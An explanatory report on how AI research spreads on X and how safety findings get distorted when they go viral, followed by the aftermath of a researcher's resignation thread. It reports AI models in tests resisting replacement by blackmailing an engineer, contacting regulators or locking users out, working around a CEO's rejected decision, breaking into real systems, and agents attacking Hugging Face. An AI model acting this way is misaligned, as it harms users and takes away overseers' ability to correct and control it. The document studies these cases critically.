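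The AI study's much larger sample makes its estimate more precise but does not reduce selection bias. A curator could get a precise estimate without this bias by shortlisting twice as many papers as usual and tossing a coin to decide whether to share each one. At AK's rate, six months would produce about 900 shared papers and as many controls. However, the curator would have to withhold papers that followers want to see, and other accounts might share them anyway.

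Neither study describes X as it is today. The biologists tweeted between December 2018 and April 2020, well before Musk bought Twitter, and the AI data end in October 2023. X has since changed how it ranks posts and treats links, and many scientists have left. Branch and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of nearly 9,200 scientists active on Twitter, in which 54% had recently quit or cut back.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

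Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025), in *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, compared promoted and unpromoted papers in computer science and physics, adjusting statistically for the authors' track records, venue, subfield and date. Promotion was associated with 44 extra citations over five years in computer science and 7 in physics. In computer science the gap widened over the first four years, which fits the idea that early citations lead to more. Highly influential citations, which software identifies from how a paper uses the work it cites, rose by a similar proportion, so the extra citations don't seem to be just courtesy mentions.

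The figure of 44 is probably less reliable than it looks. One adjustment was for the combined follower count of everyone who had posted about a paper, which is necessarily zero when nobody has. The model could tell posted papers from unposted ones almost perfectly, which left few comparable papers to work with. The citation analysis also stops with papers from 2017, so the study is older than its date suggests. By 2022, 78% of the computer science papers had at least one post, so who posts about a paper now matters more than whether anyone does.

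Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GitScholar*, found almost no relationship between likes on Twitter and later citations. They used tweets from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned arXiv, the main site for preprints, excluding those from the 30 most active bots. The correlation between a paper's likes and its citations a year later was −0.10, or 0.04 among papers with at least one like, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For stars on GitHub, where programmers share code, the correlation was 0.26, and 0.37 for AI papers from 2024 and 2025. The Twitter finding is consistent with the results for AK, since most likes came from ordinary accounts and the tweets apparently covered every field on arXiv. The researchers could not repeat the Twitter comparison with recent posts because X no longer provides its data for free.

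None of these studies looks at AI safety papers separately, and there seems to be no other study that does. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares citations and GitHub stars among papers on the safety of language models, but does not examine whether anyone promoted them. Promotion might affect safety papers as it does other AI papers, since many of the same people read both. Or it might help them less, because forums and newsletters already bring new work to a fairly small field. Some safety papers are also meant for legislators or company staff, whose decisions don't show up in citation counts.

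### Who gains from promotion?

A frontier lab can publish a blog post, brief reporters and have dozens of employees repost a paper on the morning it comes out, while an independent researcher may have only a thread. In the Branch experiment, the account with the fewest followers, about 4,000, averaged 429 views per tweet and less than one click on the link. But clicks didn't always rise with follower count. The account with the most followers, over 39,000, averaged two clicks per tweet, while Branch's own, with about 10,000, averaged 54.

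An independent researcher may therefore gain more than a lab from one share by a popular account, because the lab's paper has other publicity. But popular accounts may be more likely to share the lab's paper. AK shared 85 papers by Sergey Levine, a well-known robotics researcher at Berkeley, in less than five years. Companies also already have an advantage in citations, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025).

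Familiar names may also help a paper before it is published. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) examined submissions to the ICLR conference that were publicly visible on arXiv during review. After adjusting for reviewers' scores, visibility was worth 0.67 points to papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, but only 0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero, to papers from institutions outside the top ten.

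Weissburg and colleagues found that both accounts shared mostly American work. Between 2018 and 2021, the American share of AI papers in public repositories fell while China's rose, but the papers the two accounts shared did not follow that trend. The comparison is rough, because many affiliations were missing and employees of American organizations count as American wherever they work. Among first authors whose gender software could guess, men made up 80% for the papers AK shared and 81% for Komatsuzaki's, compared with 77% of new computing PhDs in a US survey. The gap is small, and the researchers do not accuse either curator of bias.

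Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether researchers' gender affects how much attention their work gets. *Does society show differential attention to researchers based on gender and field?* (2023) found that Twitter was the least equal of four kinds of public attention, with significant differences between men and women in 16 of 22 fields. Men had also published more in most fields, which may explain part of the difference. *Using social media to promote academic research* (2020) found no sign that articles with more women among their authors were shared less, though it may have covered fields with unusually small gender gaps.

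### Do popular accounts distort priorities?

Weissburg and colleagues warn that relying on a few curators could push research toward the topics those curators like. A student who sees one kind of paper every morning may reasonably conclude that it is what the field values. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) argues that crowd voting won't solve this, because famous authors and fashionable topics attract attention regardless of quality, and visible vote counts then draw more attention to them.

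Votes on AI papers are concentrated. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a service for keeping up with new papers, reports that the median paper on the service got 13 upvotes and the most popular got 664. It treats this concentration as support for ranking papers by votes. But concentration alone doesn't show whether people voted for the same papers because they were good or because they were already at the top of the page.

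Popular accounts can be defended on the same grounds as newsletters, because nobody can read everything. Hundreds of AI preprints appear every day. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 1,282 safety papers accepted in 2025 at the conferences it covers, about 25 a week, compared with 34 in all of 2020. Readers who ignore AK will use some other filter, such as a newsletter, a colleague's recommendations or the names of famous labs, and those are biased too. GitHub stars predict citations better than likes do, but they favor papers with useful code over theory or policy.

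Some gaps also exist before curators choose what to share. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four machine learning conferences, so even a neutral account drawing on those conferences would rarely share one.

Following several curators helps only if they share different papers. AK had also shared 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared, so someone who already followed AK would have found about 450 new papers by following Komatsuzaki for nearly five years. *Publishing Without Journals* suggests hiding authors' names by default and showing readers papers that few people have examined. A curator on X could do something similar by posting one randomly chosen new preprint a day. Most of those papers would probably be dull, but they would not be chosen for their authors' fame.

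## How are safety results distorted when they go viral?

Posts that bring a paper more readers can also leave those readers with a wrong idea of what it found, even when everybody passes it on in good faith. The change usually involves some of these steps:

1. The test conditions drop out. A researcher reports what a model did when it had certain tools, instructions and choices, and people summarizing the report mention only what it did.
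2. A rate becomes a habit. Without the conditions, "84% of runs in this scenario" sounds like a description of how the model usually behaves.
3. A screenshot replaces the source. People share a picture of a chart or a post, which has no link to the definitions, the caveats or any later changes.
4. The correction reaches fewer people. It is usually less surprising than the claim, and deleting a post doesn't notify the people who have already seen it.

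Anyone can find out whether summaries left out a result's conditions by comparing them with the source. Showing that a correction reached fewer people than the original claim requires audience figures for both, which nobody seems to have published for any of the four cases below.

Turning a rate into a habit is a mistake about conditional probability. How often a behavior occurs in real use depends on two things:

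frequency in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

A researcher who creates a situation on purpose measures how often the model shows the behavior in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. Suppose it arose in one of every million conversations (an invented figure). A rate of 84% would mean less than one case per million conversations. The measurement would still be useful, because the situation could become more common as companies give models access to email and other systems.

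### Sharing links unread

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people share what they haven't read. The study analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. For about 75% of forwarded links, the person sharing had not clicked first. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* puts the total at about 80 billion such shares in four years. Sharing without clicking was more common for politically extreme content and for content that matched the user's own politics. Sundar and colleagues concluded that political content goes viral because people react to headlines and blurbs.

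The data cover only Facebook, and the analysis focuses on political news. According to Penn State, the researchers think the result could carry over to other platforms, but they did not test this. The problem could be worse on X, where a screenshot leaves nothing to click on, or milder among researchers who read papers for work. Someone who didn't click on an article may also have read it elsewhere first.

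Even the publicity for this study lost some precision. NJIT's headline puts the likelihood that Facebook users read the articles they share at "Only one in four". But the study counted links, not users. If a minority of heavy sharers forwarded hundreds of links each without opening them, most users could still be reading what they share.

### Blackmail and whistleblowing by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published a 120-page system card with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable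 and as sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values.

Anthropic explained that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers had designed a scenario in which it could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic also reported that such extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It concluded that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

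Press accounts varied in how much of this context they included. Quartz mentioned the lack of other options, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that the emails were fictional. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure but left the scenario to the article.

The same headline also said that a safety researcher had found more "strategic deception" in Claude than in any other leading model. Fortune (2025) explained that this finding came from Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version. That version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and Apollo told it to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of the tests. Anthropic later reduced the problem and believed that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use, but it had no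 results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Someone who read only the headline would have applied the finding to the final model instead of the early version that Apollo tested.

Another result was distorted before any journalist had written about it. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, posted on X that if Claude Opus 4 thought "you" were doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock you out of your systems. In Anthropic's tests, the model had done such things when it had access to a command line and an instruction such as "act boldly". In the example Anthropic published, it was also told to follow its conscience even against normal procedures. Bowman's post didn't mention these instructions, and its use of "you" made it easy for customers to imagine the model reporting them. The headline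 of VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* then left out "egregiously".

Bowman deleted the post, explaining that people were taking it out of context and that the behavior was "not possible in normal usage". That is hard to reconcile with his revised version, which described the instructions as "unusual but not super exotic". Anthropic had advised customers to be careful with instructions to take initiative, which suggests that it expected some of them to use such instructions. The correction probably made the behavior sound too remote, after the original post had made it sound too common. The original post also remained in circulation after he deleted it, because news sites such as BGR had quoted it.

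The model did behave this way in the tests. Willison reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasized that the problem was not unique to its own. The popular version of the story exaggerated how often the behavior would occur and left out how many models were capable of it.

### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. To find the horizon, METR has the model attempt many tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from how long each task takes a person. A curve of this kind looks like this:

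probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The calculation does not include how long the model itself works.

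People often mistake METR's time horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone. They also forget that METR used software tasks, even though "software" is in the title of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). When Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, looked at posts about the paper, he found none that considered whether the trend might not apply outside software (Marcus, *The latest AI scaling graph*).

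The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology enthusiasts using METR's chart to argue that human-level AI is close, people worried about safety using it as evidence of an approaching catastrophe, and chief executives changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure job losses or the probability of a takeover. More careful writers also draw conclusions beyond what it measures. In *The most important graph in AI*, Todd writes that most valuable work is messier than METR's tasks and that AI is bad at it, but he takes the graph as a sign that this is about to change.

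METR has tried to correct these readings. The questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begin with whether the horizon is how long AI agents can act autonomously, and the answer is "No". In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors published a longer clarification (METR, 2026), with these points among others:

- AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.
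- The horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- Horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
- Some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The common reading is therefore wrong in two ways. A model with a two-hour horizon often takes much less than two hours on a two-hour task, but it also fails at about half of such tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

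According to the clarification, most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones, so METR may be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The author still stands by the long-run trend because the tasks' lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in human times barely change its slope. This argument works well for random errors, but less well if the estimates for the longest tasks are all too high or all too low. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human timings for a different reason, arguing that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers.

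In 2026 METR's time-horizon measure became harder to use because the best models could do most of the tasks. In March METR corrected a modeling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

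According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

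The summary mentions that people often misinterpreted the original plot, but it also gets the plot slightly wrong, giving the doubling time as four months when the paper's long-run figure was about seven. Four months is closer to the recent pace, since METR's January clarification describes a roughly sixfold rise in nine months, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

Critics can also claim too much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can do far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. Although he calls the charts wrong in his title, he acknowledges that METR measures performance on a benchmark, so his evidence counts mainly against forecasts that apply the chart to real work.

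### *The Illusion of Thinking* and a joke reply

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, about models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models puzzles that could be made gradually harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero above a certain difficulty. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more (Willison, 2025, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*). The result mattered to the safety debate because, if reasoning models don't really reason, warnings about far more capable models look premature. But the title goes further than the result, because a model that fails on very hard puzzles may still be reasoning on easier ones.

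*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply dated 10 June, argued that the collapse resulted mostly from how Apple had designed its tests. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes ten tokens to write (an invented figure), the answer for 15 disks is about 330,000 tokens long. A model that had the right method could still be unable to write out every move. The reply also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which a group crosses a river in a small boat, had no solution.

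Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, had written the reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus and listed the model as first author. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called the reply a "detailed rebuttal". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) named "C. Opus" of Anthropic as an author and said this might be the AI model. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) noted that a third paper called the reply "a compelling critique".

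Lawsen then explained that he had intended the rebuttal as obvious satire. The Decoder reported that he described it as full of errors and was surprised by how many people had taken it seriously. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen recalling that a researcher had told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality, so the joke looked like ordinary work.

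His explanation was public within a week of the paper, but not everyone saw it. On 20 November, Shin (2025) published notes from a machine learning journal club that had discussed the reply as genuine research by people at Anthropic. Shin corrected the notes six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. The paper's revised version explains that Claude's name is missing because of arXiv's authorship rules, but neither that note nor the abstract identifies the paper as a joke.

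The word "joke" can mislead people too. Kellogg thought the reply identified real problems in Apple's paper, and anyone can check whether a River Crossing puzzle has a solution, whatever the author intended. The output limit is a good reason not to count failures on the longest answers as failures of reasoning. It might also explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, if they could detect that a full answer wouldn't fit. Apple's result still shows that these models could not reliably write out very long solutions on their own. Lawrence Chan, another critic quoted by The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools that ordinary chatbots use, such as the ability to run code.

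### Moltbook

Moltbook, which appeared in early 2026, is a site like Reddit for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their owners. The agents post, comment and vote. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded religions, expressed hostility to humans or discussed communicating in private. Andrej Karpathy wrote a long post defending the experiment, and Musk shared it with the comment "Just the very early stages of the singularity", according to The Daily Dot. (The singularity is a predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.)

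The site showed that agents could produce huge numbers of posts, but readers couldn't tell who had written any particular one. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, a security researcher told The Verge that authorship was "close to impossible to measure", because nobody can see what generated a post before it reached the site. An owner could also tell an agent what to write. Even a post about wanting privacy that an agent wrote without instruction would be weak evidence of a secret plan, because its training data included many posts from Reddit users asking to talk in private.

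Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist (Fortune, 2026). Ning Li later examined six viral phenomena from the site in a preprint and reported that none had come from a clearly autonomous agent. According to details quoted by Complex, three came from accounts whose posting times suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two had too little history to classify.

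The correction soon became as sweeping as the original claims. MIT Technology Review reported that people had written many of the most dramatic posts. According to Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026), chief executive Gaurav Sen then wrote on X that the magazine had confirmed "that posts on Moltbook were fake". His wording could apply to every post on the site, but the investigations had looked mainly at the viral ones. Stewart himself thought the content was a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between (Fortune).

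The LessWrong post *Welcome to Moltbook* argued that most of what happened on Moltbook was real, even though a person might have written or staged any given viral post. Both could be true, because people shared posts partly for how dramatic they were. But no investigation seems to have sampled ordinary posts at random, so the proportion that agents wrote unprompted is unknown.

Some facts about the site didn't depend on who had written the posts. Particle News' *Moltbook’s AI-Only Spectacle Unravels* cites estimates that about 17,000 people were behind 1.6 to 1.7 million agents, or nearly 100 agents each. Security researchers also found that the site had exposed about 1.5 million API tokens, which programs use like passwords, and that outsiders could edit posts or impersonate agents. These security flaws were probably the most useful finding for anyone worried about AI agents, because identifying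 them required no guesses about the agents' goals.

### Alarm, dismissal and corrections

When safety results go viral without their test conditions, the distortion doesn't favor one side of the debate. The Claude and Moltbook stories were distorted toward alarm, and Apple's paper toward dismissal. The METR chart alarmed some people and encouraged others, depending on what they already expected from rapid progress. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had no test conditions to omit because it stated an opinion and reported no result.

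The corrections left out conditions too. "Not possible in normal usage", "a joke", "fake" and "wrong" are short enough to repeat, but each is broader than its evidence supports. Someone who believed the first claim and then the correction could end up wrong in the opposite direction, and more confident because they felt they had seen through the hype.

The people who made the corrections often had no obvious interest in doing so. A METR author warned against overstating the precision of the organization's own measurements, and Lawsen gave up credit for a successful rebuttal. Stewart works for an institute that warns about AI catastrophes, yet he debunked posts that might have helped its case. But these four cases are famous partly because somebody corrected them, so they can't show how often distorted results go uncorrected, or whether alarm is more common than dismissal.

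### Do vivid demonstrations invite misreading?

Some critics blame the people who announce the results. After Bowman's post, Casper Hansen, who works on language models, called some statements by Anthropic's safety staff "absolutely crazy". The Transformer article on the METR graph argues more broadly that flawed research can win over even experts if it gives a popular story "a sheen of rigor". A story about an affair and a threatened engineer was likely to spread further than a description of the test.

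A study from July 2026 raises the same problem. In a simulation of Anthropic, Claude reported concerns to the company's leadership, and the simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected them. Claude then helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that this was "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. Anthropic said that these weren't real incidents, but it also called the behavior misaligned. Lynch had good reason to worry about a model that worked around a decision by the people in charge. But many readers will take "out of control" to make the much larger claim that nobody can stop the AI.

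The main reply is that vivid demonstrations help people understand real risks. The blackmail test shows what a failure would look like, which most people can't picture from a table of failure rates. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz calls the test a warning sign for the future, though he thinks the behavior is almost impossible to trigger by accident. He blames the outrage on people who presented rare behaviors as common.

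His post also includes an analogy in which the one company that reports a danger looks "monstrously unsafe", even though it has the clearest incentive to reduce that danger. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all. If the company that discloses the most gets the worst headlines, its rivals have a reason to disclose less.

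The reply is a strong defense of publishing the tests but a weaker defense of how researchers sometimes announce them. Anthropic reported the 84% figure in the same short section where it said the blackmail scenario left no other options, so anyone quoting the figure from there could have included that condition. Bowman's first post left out the instructions given to the model. His revision added them in a few words and kept the faked drug data and the whistleblowing email, so it was about as vivid as the original and much more accurate.

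It also isn't clear that vivid tests improve understanding. Researchers could check by showing one group the 84% figure alone, a second group the figure with the test's conditions, and a third group neither, then asking all three to estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work. If the first group's estimates were much higher than the second's, the critics would have a strong case.

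Demonstrations can affect AI models as well as people. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because transcripts from the study were in the training data. Additional training largely removed the behavior, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that study when evaluating this model. It now adds a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can keep them out of future training data.

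## What followed when a researcher's resignation thread passed 100 million views?

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. The thread gave his account of what other insiders believe and his opinion about what they should do, but no experimental results.

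In the first post, Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He then argued that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power, and that the people building them sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many of them, he said, toned this down for the press but admitted their fear in private. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI kept going because they had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to get there first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

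Coxon made his proposal in the sixth post. He was optimistic about coordination and thought "warning shots" had made it easier for US labs to agree on a pace. His example was the July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. But he thought preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging lab researchers to call for different conditions.

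In interviews, Coxon added a qualification that was missing from the thread. According to Free Press Journal, he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, though he worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that neither company is acting responsibly, unless joining the race is itself irresponsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, interprets him roughly this way, as believing that the labs' safety work is real but too weak for the pressure it is under, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

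Critics pointed out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic only briefly. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) repeated a report that he had been there about six weeks, or a few months at most. Four months is better supported, because it matches both his interview with Axios and the *Washington Post*'s starting date of May. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI. His short stay makes him a weaker witness to Anthropic's habits, but it matters less for his claim about what researchers say in private, which drew on three years at two companies.

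### How the thread spread

Within 24 hours the announcement had more than 90 million views, according to the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put the count at over 100 million on 10 September. A blogger, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recorded 169 million on the morning of 13 September, along with 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts. By 25 September the figure was 173 million, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

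More than half of the views came on the first day, and only about 2% came after 13 September. The Kleine Zeitung article reported that the message had reached 171 million people, but X counts how many times a post is displayed, not how many people see it. The 169 million views that paddo recorded are for the first post alone, which contains the accusation. The proposal is five posts further down, and nobody seems to have published a view count for it.

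Earlier resignations had spread much less. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his announcement got 6 million views. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic got about 1 million. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. He was more senior than Coxon and gave a similar warning, but Coxon's thread got more than 28 times as many views.

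There are at least three explanations for the difference. paddo credits the replies, because lab employees had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time several agreed publicly. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks the message was old and people had finally become scared enough to believe it. Coxon also prepared well. He told CNN he had revised the thread several times with a friend, hoping it would go "a bit viral", and says he asked about ten people to share it. Daniel Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes.

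The timing is compatible with paddo's explanation. Stanciuc's article quotes the most important reply and came out just after midnight in San Francisco, so the reply was posted within hours of the thread, and most of the first day's views could have come after it. But the reply could equally have been a result of the thread already spreading. Three resignations are too few to separate these causes, especially when the public mood, the wording and the replies all changed together.

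### Replies from inside the labs

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

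Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "extreme caution" was needed, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said, speaking for themselves, that the labs should slow down. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, gave a much higher estimate of the risk, 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's official statement to CBS was blander and praised the company's safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets.

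The estimates soon lost precision as other people repeated them. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. The summary at the top of paddo's post puts Hubinger's estimate at more than 10% "this decade", which makes it far more alarming. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist made the opposite mistake in *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*, changing Coxon's deadline to ten years. The Free Press Journal profile attached the same condition about regulation to Hubinger's figure as to Williams's, although the post Stanciuc quotes contains no such condition.

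All of these figures are personal estimates, but they are good evidence for the claim Coxon was best placed to make, that some of the people building AI privately fear it. They don't show how common that fear is. Fewer than ten employees replied in the accounts above, and someone at Anthropic who thought Coxon was talking nonsense might have preferred not to reply. As evidence of broader support, Johnston mentions that more than 1,000 lab employees had endorsed pacing AI development in July, but a person can want a slower pace without expecting extinction. An anonymous survey of lab staff would measure the fear far better than replies on X.

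Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. He had a point about expertise, because pretraining is not alignment research and Coxon had moved to safety work only a week before he resigned. But the objection doesn't apply to Hubinger, whose job is alignment.

### What did the thread cause?

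The thread clearly prompted Coxon's interviews, a good part of the press coverage and the replies that discuss it. Axios described a "ferocious news cycle" that began with posts by two Anthropic employees. People who agree on little else also reacted. The investor Bill Ackman called the thread worrying, Senator Ted Cruz called it "scary as hell", and the writer Alex Berenson wanted a global commission on AI risk.

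Some of the coverage was critical. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. The objection is a little too strong, because the thread suggests a possible ban and something for lab researchers to do, but none of its seven posts tells members of the public what they should do.

It is much harder to say what the thread contributed to other events that September, because other AI news was also drawing attention. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. The Hugging Face attack was still recent. Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but he had started before Coxon resigned.

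Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September, four days after the thread. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it in writing. Amodei responded to the thread the day after the essay appeared, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The thread may not have prompted the essay, which opens with self-improving AI systems and the Hugging Face attack, both of which were concerns before Coxon resigned. Anthropic may have planned the essay for months or brought it forward because of him, and no public evidence shows which.

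Coxon and Amodei disagreed mainly on whether pacing agreements between US labs would be enough and whether companies should be the ones to decide. paddo contrasts Coxon's proposed temporary ban with Amodei's statement that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and concludes that Amodei accepted the diagnosis but prescribed the opposite. That overstates the difference, because Coxon also welcomed pacing agreements in his sixth post.

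Johnston writes that, according to polling by Blue Rose Research, the salience of AI (how much it matters to the public) rose more in one week than in the past year. He links to an X post by David Shor, who runs the polling firm. The post's ID number, which encodes the time, dates it to 16 September. If the week ended around then, it included the thread, Amodei's essay and probably the reporting on Anthropic's fourth incident. Johnston gives no percentages, question wording or sample size, and the comparison depends heavily on the earlier trend. For example, the statement would be true if salience had risen by one point in a year and then by two points in a week. The poll may well be sound, but it would show only that opinion moved after the thread, which doesn't establish that the thread caused the change.

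### The backlash, and an attempt to measure it

Within days, many accounts on X were attacking people who warn about AI. They called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

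The accusations were not new. Nearly a year earlier, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had questioned the motives of some safety groups, alleging in separate comments that certain advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes.

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the new wave of attacks. He published his analysis in Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, a nonprofit he founded that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so he belongs to one of the camps in the dispute he was studying. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, then sorted their posts into nine categories by the kind of attack they made. Posts in all nine categories spiked just after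 Coxon's resignation.

Johnston concluded that an "overlapping web" of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives had produced and amplified much of the backlash. The web included two industry-linked political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. But he also found that commentators with no known industry ties had posted heavily, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

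The analysis shows that well-connected people attacked AI safety on X that month and describes how they did it. It can't show how much of the discussion they accounted for, because Johnston chose accounts that had promoted the attacks and has no count of all posts on the subject. We also can't use it to estimate what share of the critics have industry ties unless the searches found critics with and without ties equally easily, and prominent political accounts are easier to find than obscure ones.

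The spikes are weak evidence of coordination because people who had never met would also post at the same time when reacting to a post with more than 90 million views in a day. If Johnston had gathered dozens of accounts that support AI safety, their posts would probably have spiked that week too.

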